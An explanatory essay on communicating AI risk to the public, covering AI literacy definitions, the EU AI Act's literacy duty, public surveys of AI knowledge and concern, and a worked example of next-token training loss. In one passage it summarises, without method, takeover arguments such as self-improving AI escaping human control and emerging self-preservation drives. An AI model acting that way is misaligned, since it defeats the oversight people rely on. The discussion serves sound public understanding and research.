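# Technical explanation and future scenarios in public understanding of AI risk

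## The dispute over how the public should learn about AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems cause harm, either now or as they become more capable. Journalists, teachers, officials and researchers inform the public about it, usually in very little space, and they disagree about how to use that space. A newspaper reporter with 1,000 words, for example, could explain how a company makes a chatbot, including where the text comes from, what the company rewards, and why the chatbot gets facts wrong so fluently. She could instead describe what later systems might do, including things that no system has done yet. She could also cover both, but she would need a reason for how she divided the space.

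She will need four terms in any case. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers instead of rules a programmer wrote. Training automatically adjusts those numbers, over many examples, until the model's output comes close to what its developer wants. A large language model is a model trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner.

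### How to spend 1,000 words

Supporters of explaining how AI systems work argue that this knowledge helps people question systems the press has never covered. A reader who knows that a developer chose the training data, and that somebody decided the product was good enough to release, can put sensible questions to the seller of an unfamiliar hiring tool, but can do little with a story about a rogue machine in 2040 except believe it or not. Long and Magerko (2020), in *What is AI Literacy?*, also warned that widespread misconceptions about AI can lead to misdirected regulation. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States and found that they mostly recognised failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often did not know about those that begin earlier, such as in how a developer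 collects and uses data. Many supporters also make the distraction claim, that attention to existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects) reduces attention to the damage AI systems already do.

The argument for writing about future AI systems is that laws take years to make, so the public needs to hear about dangers early. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a large language model. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), describes the postponement of duties for high-risk systems as the most consequential of the changes. If voters hear of a danger only after it has harmed people, the law will come some years after the harm. Societies have survived learning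 about most technologies this way, but they could not learn from a disaster that caused human extinction. Even an accurate article about today's chatbot describes a product that its maker will soon replace. Such an article may also falsely reassure people. For example, "It only predicts the next word" describes how the developer trained the system, but it sounds like a limit on what the system can do.

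A middle position is that readers need both kinds of knowledge. They need the mechanism to judge whether a scenario could happen, and the scenario to see why details such as training data matter. Li and colleagues make a similar point, drawing on research about learning. They argue that people who understand what lies behind a failure can reason about it in unfamiliar settings, which is useful because AI systems keep turning up in new ones. For their survey, they wrote 24 short scenarios about an invented chatbot to illustrate 12 ways in which such systems fail, and gave each participant one to think through. They modelled these scenarios on publicly reported incidents, so the survey did not test whether the same understanding carries over to systems that nobody has built. The middle position is plausible as an account of learning, but it doesn't settle how a reporter should divide limited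 space between explanation and scenario.

### What definitions of AI literacy include

Researchers, lawmakers and education ministries have already written down what people ought to know about AI. AI literacy, broadly, is the knowledge and skills a person needs to use AI systems, judge their output and take part in decisions about them. Technical literacy is the part that concerns how these systems are built, trained and run. Definitions of AI literacy differ in how much they include about the future.

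Long and Magerko define AI literacy as a set of competencies for evaluating AI critically, communicating and collaborating with it, and using it as a tool at home, at work and online. They identified 17 competencies from a review of 150 documents, including university syllabi, textbooks, opinion polls and papers on AI ethics. They do not require programming skill, since most people who live with AI will never write code.

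| Question | Competencies |
|---|---|
| What is AI? | Recognising AI; understanding intelligence; interdisciplinarity; general versus narrow AI |
| What can AI do? | AI's strengths and weaknesses; imagining future AI |
| How does AI work? | Representations; decision-making; the steps of machine learning; the human role in AI; data literacy; learning from data; interpreting data critically; action and reaction; sensors |
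| How should AI be used? | Ethics |
| How do people perceive AI? | Programmability |

Nine of the 17 competencies concern how AI works, and two touch on future systems. For "imagining future AI", Long and Magerko want learners to think up possible applications and consider their effects, because they think long-term policy requires it. They suggest that teachers use design fictions, which are accounts of imaginary products. The ethics competency includes "the singularity", the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, which they introduce as an idea popularized by science fiction.

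The same list of ethical issues includes the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and the car drives at 125 mph. This example deserves more attention than it gets there, because the car does what the passenger said instead of what he meant, and many serious warnings about more capable systems are about the same problem. Long and Magerko place it under ethical decision-making and do not connect it with the singularity. A teacher working from their list could easily present the speeding car as an engineering problem while treating the singularity as folklore.

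So future risks are covered, but only thinly, and some of the content is out of date. Two and a half years before ChatGPT, Long and Magerko wrote that humans were still better at most tasks requiring creativity, emotion, knowledge transfer or social interaction. That claim should be revised before anyone teaches it.

The EU defines AI literacy in law. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the AI Act as it has stood since 27 July 2026. Article 3 defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow "providers, deployers and affected persons" to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to become aware of the opportunities, risks and possible harm. Providers develop AI systems and bring them to market, while deployers use them for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

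Article 4 requires providers and deployers to address the AI literacy of their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. This duty is narrower than the definition of AI literacy, which also covers affected persons. A newspaper that uses an AI system to transcribe interviews must therefore address its reporters' AI literacy, but the Act does not require it to do the same for its readers.

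The AI literacy duty has applied since February 2025. The original wording, reproduced in *Article 4 AI literacy* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". A proposal to replace the mandatory duty followed in November 2025, as Digital Watch reported in *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. It was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules. Parliament and Council reached a compromise, which the European Parliament (2026) adopted on 16 June. The compromise came into force on 27 July.

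The duty survived in a weaker form. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but under a new sentence they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Some of the work moves to public bodies: the Commission and the member states must support organisations, the Commission must publish practical examples, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member state representatives, must adopt recommendations that set out common objectives. A regulator can still ask a company what it did, but can no longer easily object that the staff did not learn enough. In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, nevertheless advises organisations to keep records, because a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of their duty of care if someone is harmed.

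The duty in Article 4 covers only some future risks. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which includes harm that has not happened yet. In practice, though, the duty depends on the tools an organisation uses, and the Bundesnetzagentur advises considering the risks of the specific system in its specific context. The duty therefore covers a foreseeable accident with this year's software, but not what a much more capable successor might do. The Act's definition of "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models extends further into the future and includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects, but Article 4 does not oblige anyone to learn about systemic risk.

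The OECD and European Commission's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) sets out a framework for primary and secondary education. The two bodies released a draft in May 2025 and the final version on 18 June 2026, after more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries had commented. The framework has four domains: engage with AI, create with AI, manage AI and shape AI. Singh (2026), in *We finally have a definition · it's still half the problem*, counts 19 competences in the final version, whereas the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AILit Framework* still lists 22, the number in the draft.

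According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the framework integrates ethical questions throughout: fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy, intellectual property, misinformation and environmental sustainability. All of these are problems with existing systems. The list omits existential risk and human control over more capable systems. Teachers could raise either topic in a lesson on shaping AI, but they would have to think of it themselves. The omission matters because the framework will inform the AI literacy part of PISA 2029, the OECD's international test of fifteen-year-olds, and schools tend to teach what such tests measure. Singh complains instead that the framework offers guidance but no money for training teachers.

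### From Wiener to "Pacing the Frontier"

The dispute is much older than any of these documents. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that learning machines might act too fast for their makers to intervene, and that people should be sure they had given such a machine the purpose they really wanted. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a well-known program that learned to play checkers, replied in the same journal a few months later. He wrote that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.

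Wiener offered a scenario and Samuel explained a mechanism, the same two options the newspaper had to choose between. Samuel's explanation did not rule out the scenario, because Wiener was worried about what people would put into the machine.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good extended the scenario to an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed humans in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to remain under control. Good remarked that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction.

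Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT turned the discussion back to the people using computers. He had written ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, but she still asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Her reaction is a problem for anyone who expects technical explanation to be enough. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not hand some decisions to computers, however capable the computers become.

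In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison has been popular ever since. The argument depends on how far off dangerous systems are, and a description of present systems cannot establish that by itself.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern machine learning. The statement did not explain how extinction might come about, which made it easy to criticise for those who already thought existential risk a diversion from present harms.

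In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In the industry, "the frontier" means the most capable models at a given time. The letter made it even harder to divide the two camps into people who know how the systems work and people who worry about where they lead.

### What speakers in recorded debates disagree about

Anecdotes like these are weak evidence of which arguments people use most. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong counted the arguments made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, often about technology. They first posted the study in December 2025, and their September 2026 revision covers episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, with two episodes missing.

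Large language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summaries into conclusions and the premises that support them. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared the results and made the final decision. Every premise was labelled as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. This produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances. For three topics, the models then paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and looked for the premises on which they clashed.

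The guests disagreed most about existential risk. Of 209 conclusions on it, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82.0% of the 9,182 pairs. The contradiction rate was 36.9% for jobs and 25.7% for human relationships.

Few of the clashes over existential risk came down to present facts. Facts made up 38.6% of the premises in these arguments but only 19.0% of the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the root disagreements and forecasts 25.7%, both well above their share of the premises. Value judgements made up 11.1% of the root disagreements.

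Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about the risk. LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, thinks it is impossible to control a superintelligence permanently. The analysis traced their disagreement to three questions: whether capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether society can rely on developing countermeasures, as it has with earlier technologies, when a disaster would leave no second chance.

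Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments on existential risk by the causal story each relies on. "Optimistic" here means only that the speaker plays down existential risk, and some of these speakers are pessimistic about AI's other effects.

| Argument | Side | Times used | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals eliminates humanity | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
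| Technology runs ahead of human control | Pessimistic | 11 | 10 |
| Self-improving AI escapes control | Pessimistic | 10 | 10 |
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | Optimistic | 10 | 10 |
| The danger is human misuse, not AI acting by itself | Optimistic | 8 | 8 |
| AI lacks the evolved drives that would make it a threat | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| Complacency and denial delay safety work | Pessimistic | 6 | 6 |
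| Other catastrophic threats deserve priority | Optimistic | 5 | 5 |
| Fear of doom brings harmful rules and crowds out real concerns | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |
| The first failure may be irreversible | Pessimistic | 3 | 3 |
| Fiction and culture have taught people to fear AI | Optimistic | 2 | 2 |

The last five rows come from a group that Koçak and colleagues titled "Is precaution premature — or already overdue?", which is close to the question facing the newspaper. Ng's interview also belongs to this strand. He argued that talk of aligning future general AI with human values distracts from immediate problems such as job displacement. Complaints about distraction and fiction are surprisingly rare, given their prominence in arguments over public communication. Selection may partly explain this, since guests who think existential risk is a waste of time have little reason to discuss it in an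 interview.

Speakers stated 95.1% of their forecasts outright but left 32.3% of their causal claims unsaid, and the models had to infer them. A listener therefore usually hears the prediction but often misses a step that is supposed to lead to it. Since the two sides also clash most over causal claims, explaining that missing step is probably a better use of the reporter's 1,000 words than adding another forecast. This favours a version of the middle position in which the technical part of the article explains whatever the scenario depends on.

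The numbers warrant some caution. Two doctoral students checked the extracted arguments and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. They worked from 30 of the summaries written by the language models, not from the interviews, so they would have missed anything the summaries lost or distorted. The same 30 summaries had been used in an earlier check, after which the results improved. The corpus is also limited to one podcast with one host, whose guests are mostly experts or close to it. It includes the guests' side of the conversation but no data on what listeners believed before or after.

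## Finding out what people already know and fear

The reporter needs to know which step her readers are missing before she can explain it. If she guesses wrong, she may spend 300 words on something they already know and fail to correct the misunderstanding that makes the rest of her article hard to follow. Teachers have the same problem with a class, and officials with the people who answer a consultation. They can all find out by asking, although the wording and order of the questions affect the answers.

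It is best to start with an open question, which people answer in their own words, because people who have just read a list of risks tend to repeat items from it. Factual questions should follow, and then separate questions about concern, since a person can know a lot about AI and worry very little, or the reverse. The order of these last two sets is less certain, because someone who has just done badly on a quiz might feel more worried, or might feel that she has no right to an opinion. A researcher with a large sample can put the concern questions first for half the respondents and compare the answers. A teacher with thirty pupils can just collect one sheet before handing out the next.

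### What comes to mind first

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults what type of AI they thought of first. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction (including films such as *The Terminator*), 7% named images or videos, and 6% named generative AI or large language models. Fewer than 0.5% named agents.

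A chatbot is therefore a good place to start an explanation, because it is the kind of AI readers are most likely to have in mind already. Before describing an agent going wrong, the reporter has to explain what an agent is, because a reader who imagines AI as a box that produces text won't see how it could delete files or spend money.

The 8% figure doesn't show how much fiction shapes people's fears, because Pew asked about AI in general. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT first may still picture a robot when a headline mentions extinction. A reporter who wants to know what people fear should also ask an open-ended question about that, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?" Without "if anything", the question implies that people ought to be worried.

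Open answers take work to analyse because someone has to read them and sort them into categories, which are never perfect. Pew's coders put 16% of the answers under "other", and a further 8% of respondents gave no answer. They also separated chatbots from generative AI and large language models, although a person who writes "ChatGPT" and a person who writes "language models" may mean the same product. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 US adults spoke their answers into a microphone, and the consultancy transcribed and categorised them. Speaking takes less effort than typing, so this probably gives the coders more material.

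Few reporters or teachers could do anything on this scale, but they don't need to. A reporter can phone ten people, and a teacher can ask pupils to write down everything they think happens between sending a question to a chatbot and reading the answer. Their answers will reveal mistakes that the writer of a multiple-choice test would not have thought of.

### Testing knowledge instead of asking about it

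Surveys often ask people how much they know or have heard about AI, because such questions are quick to answer and don't feel like a test. In Pew's survey, 48% said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in December 2022, when the question still came with a short description of AI. Among people who use chatbots, 37% were extremely or very confident in their ability to use them. A reporter can't work out what to explain from either figure, because people can hear a lot about AI without hearing how it works, and can feel confident using a chatbot while holding almost any belief about what happens inside it.

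A more basic problem is that people with a mistaken picture of a machine usually think they understand it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how each one works. People lowered their ratings after trying to do this. People also compare themselves with different groups, so a student who sits next to future engineers may call her knowledge basic, while her grandfather, who knows much less, calls his good.

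Factual questions avoid these problems. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults several such questions and published the full dataset. Mishra (2026) analysed the answers in *How do people think AI works?*

| Question | Most accurate answer | Chose it | Most common wrong answer | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write text and answer questions with it | 86% | Play video games, or control robots | 5% each |
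| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% | Programmers wrote down rules for writing | 33% |
| What does it do when it answers? | It guesses which words should come next | 28% | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| What is a hallucination? | The AI makes something up | 51% | The AI creates images in its mind | 21% |

Most people know what a chatbot does, but far fewer know how it works. When people were asked how a chatbot produces its answers, barely more than a quarter chose word prediction, the correct option. Random guessing among the four options would have produced about 25%. But people did not choose at random, since almost half picked the same wrong answer. Another 21% thought the chatbot follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human writes each reply. A reporter can address a widespread mistake more easily than general ignorance,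 because she can state it and correct it in two sentences.

Regular users did no better than the public as a whole. Only 27% of them chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, and their differences from the public are not meaningful given the full sample's margin of error of 3.2 points. Using AI evidently teaches people little on its own about how it works, perhaps because typing a question into a chatbot feels much like using a search engine. Readers who use AI at work every day may need the explanation as much as anyone.

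Mishra suggests that people who think of a chatbot as a database may trust it too much, because they take generated text for verified facts. The same belief also makes many scenarios about more capable systems harder to accept. Those scenarios assume that a model could do something its developer did not expect, and a person who pictures a database has little reason to think so.

Two of these questions need changes before anyone reuses them. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so "looking it up" is partly right for some products. A fairer question would specify a chatbot working without web search. The question about hallucinations mostly tests whether people know the word. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but somebody could know this from experience without having met the term. Li and colleagues' survey described such failures instead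 of relying on the term, and its participants mostly recognised invented facts. The wording is probably only part of the reason, because the participants came from Prolific, an online platform where people take surveys for pay, and may know more about chatbots than the average adult.

YouGov, another polling organisation, has asked Americans what LLM stands for, which again tests vocabulary. It told them not to look up the answer, but nobody can enforce that in an online survey. A better question describes a situation and asks for an explanation. For example, a chatbot recommends a book that does not exist, and people choose the most likely reason. The wrong options should be mistakes that people really make, and the answers to the open question are a good source of them.

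### Failures people notice and failures they miss

People who know a fact in a quiz may still fail to recognise a problem when they meet one, so Li and colleagues designed scenarios to test whether they do. The scenarios feature an invented chatbot, Waso, so that opinions about a real product would not affect the answers. Eight experts in responsible AI judged which failure each scenario illustrated. In one of these everyday situations, a user preparing a trivia night asks for all the African countries that start with K, and Waso says there are none. In another, a user is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, and Waso suggests a recipe with a cereal that contains nuts.

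People can catch mistakes like these because they can compare the answer with something they know, such as the existence of Kenya. Problems are harder to spot when a student researching a current event receives long excerpts from a paywalled article, or when somebody looking for a fun place to visit receives an address with a real person's name, email address and phone number. The answer the student receives may look perfectly helpful, but the failure lies in what the developer collected and how the developer used it. People often missed failures of this kind, so Li and colleagues conclude that someone can be competent at using generative AI and still not know about the potentially harmful ways companies develop it. This fits the poor scores of regular users in the Searchlight survey.

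The participants also named a wide variety of risks once they had a concrete situation in front of them, whereas some earlier research had suggested that many people are aware of only a narrow set of risks to society. People may therefore give short answers to a general question because of how it is asked, rather than because they know of few risks. But Li and colleagues left out the resources that AI systems consume, because this problem tends not to show up in a single exchange with a chatbot. Dangers that build up over years don't show up there either, so a reporter who wants to know what her readers think of them would have to write different scenarios.

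### Measuring concern

Pew also asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. Four in ten expected a negative effect, 16% a positive one, and 31% an equal mix, while 13% were not sure. People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on them personally, with 31% expecting it to be negative and 23% positive. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults, but familiarity does not seem to have reassured them, as they were more likely to expect a negative effect both on society and on themselves.

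Such a question helps track opinion, but the answers don't show what people fear. A woman who expects to lose her job and a man who expects human extinction could both choose "very negative". Asking about 20 years also combines harms AI systems already cause with harms that may never happen. More specific questions help a little. In the same survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

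The form of a question can change the results a good deal, even when the subject stays the same. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) surveyed 139 students, most of them in computer science or data science at a private American university, between November 2024 and February 2025. The students first rated their concern about 12 named risks on a scale from 1 to 5. They then read descriptions of ten AI applications that mentioned no risks, and rated how risky each one was and how willing they would be to adopt it.

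The mean rating was 3.70 for the named risks and 3.10 for the applications. Yu and colleagues also give the second figure as 2.98, which is the one that matches the average of their ten separate ratings, so the gap may be somewhat larger than they say in their discussion. Some examples:

| Risk | Concern when named | Application | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 3.98 | A smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits | 3.14 |
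| Bias and fairness | 3.37 | A platform that ranks job applicants | 3.10 |
| Autonomous weapons | 3.81 | Drones that respond to threats automatically | 3.45 |
| Job displacement | 3.69 | AI-driven automation in manufacturing | 2.82 |
| Social inequalities | 3.55 | A learning platform that adapts its content | 2.43 |
| Psychological impacts | 3.63 | An assistant that manages tasks and routines | 2.38 |

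Yu and colleagues conclude that students know about risks in the abstract but often fail to recognise them in practice. This may be right, and it would matter to any teacher who relies on a list of risks. But the students answered two different questions, one about their concern over privacy across every use of AI and the other about the riskiness of one household product. Someone could worry a great deal about data security and reasonably think a smart-home assistant is a minor part of the problem. There is also no correct rating for a learning platform, so a lower rating isn't by itself a mistake. For bias, where the application was a hiring tool, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

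The students gave their lowest rating among the named risks to "general AI risks", at 2.99. A reporter who asked these students only about AI risk in general would have found much less concern than one who asked them about privacy or misuse. None of the 12 items mentioned human extinction or loss of control over AI systems, so the results don't show how seriously the students take existential risk.

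Another difference between the scenarios is that Yu and colleagues described a product that works as intended and left the students to imagine what might go wrong, while in Li and colleagues' scenarios something has already gone wrong. A reporter should consider this difference before copying either set. It is best to measure concern in several forms and report each separately, with the exact wording, because an average would hide the differences that matter for deciding what to write.

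### Whether knowledge lowers concern

Many scientists, companies and officials assume that people worry about a technology because they know too little about it. Social scientists call this the deficit model, a name its critics gave it in the years after 1985, when a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, started a campaign to improve the public's understanding of science. The model appeals to anyone who wants the public to accept something, because it implies that education can overcome opposition. If it were right, explaining how AI works would also calm people down, and a reporter who explained it would have to ask whether she was informing her readers or reassuring them.

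Nick Allum and colleagues tested the deficit model in 2008 by combining 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts had more favourable attitudes to science in general, but the relationship was weak. It varied little between countries and much more between fields of science and technology. So the model is partly right about science in general, but applying it to a particular technology requires evidence about that technology.

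A 2012 study of climate change by Dan Kahan and colleagues was stronger evidence against the deficit model. They tested the scientific knowledge and numerical skill of about 1,500 Americans and asked how serious a risk climate change posed. Since most climate scientists are worried, the deficit model predicts that people who know more science will worry more. But the people with the highest scores were slightly less concerned on average, and they disagreed with each other more. Among people with egalitarian and community-minded values, those with higher scores were a little more concerned, while among people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, those with higher scores were less concerned. Kahan and colleagues argued that people use their reasoning skills to defend their group's position.

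The same could happen with AI if opinions on it become part of people's political identity. There are early signs of this in the United States. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier there had been no meaningful difference. These figures measure confidence in companies rather than concern about risk, and two surveys are too few to establish a trend. Still, officials planning AI literacy campaigns should record people's political views along with their knowledge, because an average could stay the same while two groups move apart.

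Research on AI itself gives little support to the idea that knowing more reassures people. Li and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT in which people who knew more about it perceived greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Yu and colleagues' survey of students points in a similar direction. Students in computer science and data science were more concerned about named risks than the 23 students from other fields, and also more willing to adopt AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in how risky they found the ten applications. Yu and colleagues suspect that technical training makes students overconfident, but the students may simply have seen more uses for the products. The survey can't show what the training did, because the comparison group had only 23 people and the students chose their own subjects.

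According to the description of the dataset *Scientific Literacy on the Perception of AI Risks* (2025), technological literacy affects how risky people find AI only indirectly, through their personal stakes in the technology. But the description also recommends ways to reduce the public's perception of risk, including greater respect for scientific authority. It thus abandons the deficit model's explanation of why people worry but keeps the model's goal of making them worry less. Surveys of opinion cannot show whether people worry too much.

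Marketing researchers Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, that people with lower AI literacy are typically more receptive to AI. They drew this from a comparison of countries and six further studies, and it contradicted a widespread expectation, revealed in four surveys they ran, that people with higher literacy would be more receptive. As the Advertising Research Foundation's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds* explains, literacy here means objective knowledge about AI, and receptivity means interest in having AI complete tasks. This definition of AI literacy is narrower than the usual one.

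Longoni and her co-authors explain the link by arguing that people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it does something that seems to require uniquely human qualities, such as writing a poem. The link changes for tasks that people don't associate with such qualities. Different views of how capable or ethical AI is do not explain the link, and neither does fear of AI's impact on humanity. People may therefore be receptive to using AI, for example to write their emails, even if they fear what it will do to humanity.

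The researchers conclude that companies may reduce AI's appeal by demystifying it, and that an aura of magic could help sales. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) acknowledges that the same aura may lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do. A journalist or teacher has no product to sell and can accept less enthusiasm in exchange for an accurate picture. She should know about this trade-off in advance, though, because people who hoped for a more enthusiastic public may judge her explanation a failure.

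These surveys don't show that explaining AI makes people more afraid, because they compare people who already differ in what they know, as well as in education, age and interest. To measure an explanation's effect, a researcher has to give it to some people and withhold it from others.

### What AI experts know about AI safety

The deficit model is also applied to experts. Researchers who worry about existential risk sometimes say that colleagues who don't worry have never read the arguments. Field (2025) tested this claim in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses in all. He estimates the response rate at about 10%. Two thirds of the respondents were academics,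 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. They could answer that they had never heard of a term, had heard of it, knew a little, knew a fair amount or knew it well.

| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
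|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The thesis that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as continued operation | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

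Field's abstract contains an error that others could easily repeat. It gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence, but this is the share who claimed to know it well or a fair amount. Another 16% must have known a little, and some of the remaining 63% had heard of the term without knowing what it means, so the true share is at least 37%. Checking a survey's answer categories before quoting a striking figure helps avoid this kind of error.

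The respondents who were least concerned about catastrophic risk were the least familiar with the safety terms. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. The safety researchers were slightly less familiar with machine learning than the other respondents were, especially with difficult concepts.

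Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The influence could also run in the opposite direction, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Field gave each respondent a short text to read during the survey. Most of the texts were warnings about advanced technology, and reading them did not clearly change respondents' opinions.

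The familiarity ratings are self-reported, and nobody checked whether people who claimed to know a term could explain it. People may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% had little or no familiarity with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is close to what the thesis predicts. Experts were also unfamiliar with specialised terms in their own field. Empirical risk minimisation is a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, but 43% had at most heard of it.

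The sample limits what anyone can conclude about experts in general. Only about 10% of the people contacted responded, and those with strong views on AI safety may have been more likely to answer. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. They may not resemble safety researchers elsewhere, who include many machine learning engineers.

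Field's questions about concern also show how much a question's wording can affect the result. When he asked whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 77% agreed, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention. A reporter could cite the first figure to write that experts are worried, or the second to write that they are not.

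An interviewer can check what experts know instead of relying on their job titles. If a machine learning researcher dismisses existential risk, she can ask which argument for it he finds most plausible and where it goes wrong. His answer will show whether he knows the argument. She should likewise question a safety researcher who describes how companies train their models, to check whether he knows that subject.

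## Explaining how current AI systems are built and what that implies

Companies build AI systems in several stages, and an account that covers only the first is out of date, since it describes a system from about 2020. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, summarizes the process in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The company builds a large computer, uses it to train a model on a very large collection of data, and then applies other techniques to bring out what the model can already do. A reporter needs to understand the later stages because they are now so important to arguments about risk, even if only two or three sentences about them reach her readers.

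### Learning to predict text

Developers call the first stage pretraining. A program feeds the model a passage of text, and the model scores every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a current model chooses among tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Suppose the passage begins "The capital of Australia is" and there are only three candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which here is 11.11.

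| Candidate | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Canberra | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | +0.76 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

The next word in the passage is "Canberra", which the model gave a probability of only 0.24. Developers measure the error by the loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which here is about 1.43. The loss would be zero if the model had given "Canberra" a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if it had given it a probability of 0.01.

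Training then changes the model to lower the loss next time. The last column of the table gives the direction and relative size of the change to each score. For the right word, this is one minus the word's probability, and for a wrong word it is minus the word's probability. The score for "Canberra" therefore goes up, "Sydney" goes down almost as much, and "Melbourne" hardly moves because its probability was low. If the scores changed by exactly these amounts, "Canberra" would have a score of 1.76, "Sydney" 1.33 and "Melbourne" −0.09. The probability of "Canberra" would rise to 0.55, and the loss would fall to 0.60. A real training program can't set the scores directly, so it works out how each of the model's adjustable numbers contributed to them, changes each number very slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

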